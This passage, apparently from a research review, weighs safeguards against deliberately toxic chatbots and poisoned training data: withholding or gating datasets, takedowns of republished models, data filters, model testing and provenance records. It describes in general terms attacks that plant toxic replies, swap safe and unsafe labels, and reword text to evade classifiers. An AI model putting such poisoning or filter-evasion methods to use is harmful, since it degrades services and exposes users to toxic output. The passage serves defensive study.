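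Response editing adds little to the risk of deliberately toxic chatbots, because better-known methods that need fewer resources already exist. Rewriting and planted replies are more worrying, since many services depend on classifiers to filter posts and training data. Even research on attacks can help protect those services. Weeks and colleagues published their code and toxic conversations so that others could develop defences. Two of those colleagues, Cheruvu and Kanchi, later worked on Optimus, a defence against the same kind of attack.

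### Safeguards and their limits

Researchers can withhold the most dangerous material, as Fang and colleagues did when they released their method for producing toxic datasets but not the large datasets themselves. Withholding the datasets stops people who lack the skill or computing power to run the method, and it delays everyone else. It also makes the results harder for other researchers to check.

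Gated access is a compromise between open release and no release. People must log in or apply before they can download a dataset or model, but anyone who is approved can then publish a copy. Sokhansanj notes that copies of models on Hugging Face don't necessarily require the login that the original publisher required, and the same could happen with a dataset. Gating may still discourage casual misuse and give the publisher a record of who obtained the original.

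Removing a model after publication has a similar problem, because copies of it stay available. People have compressed and republished each modified model in 10a Labs' count 2.4 times on average. One account had published 936 compressed copies before its profile disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs reports that further copies persist elsewhere. It infers from this that removing originals hardly reduces availability, though it didn't compare downloads before and after a removal. Action against the main distributors might reduce it more, since three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies.

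Companies that fine-tune models for customers have more control, because they can inspect the customer's data and test the trained model before anyone uses it. The evidence on inspecting data is mixed. Weeks and colleagues found that attackers could easily evade several toxicity filters, including Perspective API, by adapting their text. But rewording barely affected the detector in Optimus, a defence by Cheruvu and colleagues that, unlike earlier ones, didn't require the defender to know in advance what kind of toxic language to expect. An and colleagues found that detectors can still miss harmful material inside harmless examples.

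For this reason, a company should test the trained model as well as the data. Testing the model would also catch cases where harmless fine-tuning had accidentally made it more toxic. The tests should include hostile messages, because Kim and Lee's intermediate chatbot appeared almost perfectly civil without them. Testing doesn't help with models that people download and run on their own computers, which, as WYSU points out, the developers can't monitor.

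Provenance records, which show where each example came from and who has edited it, could protect developers who train on other people's data. A developer could use them to discover that someone had swapped the safe and unsafe replies in a well-known dataset before republishing it. They would be less useful against the attack that Weeks and colleagues studied, because the planted replies really do come from users. A record of which account wrote those replies might still help the developer find and remove that account's other messages.

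Filters and defensive training have more experimental support than the other safeguards. None of the studies discussed here measured how much misuse gated access or provenance records would prevent, so the main argument for them is that they require few resources.

Researchers who edit responses also have to decide whether to publish the originals. The edited replies are enough to train a civil chatbot, but other researchers need the originals to see what the edits changed and to train the comparison models missing from the HSPD experiment. Publishing the edited dataset openly and giving the originals to researchers on request would preserve most of the benefit to research. It would do little to stop someone who can collect toxic replies from Reddit, but it would avoid giving them a ready-made set of toxic replies matched with civil ones.
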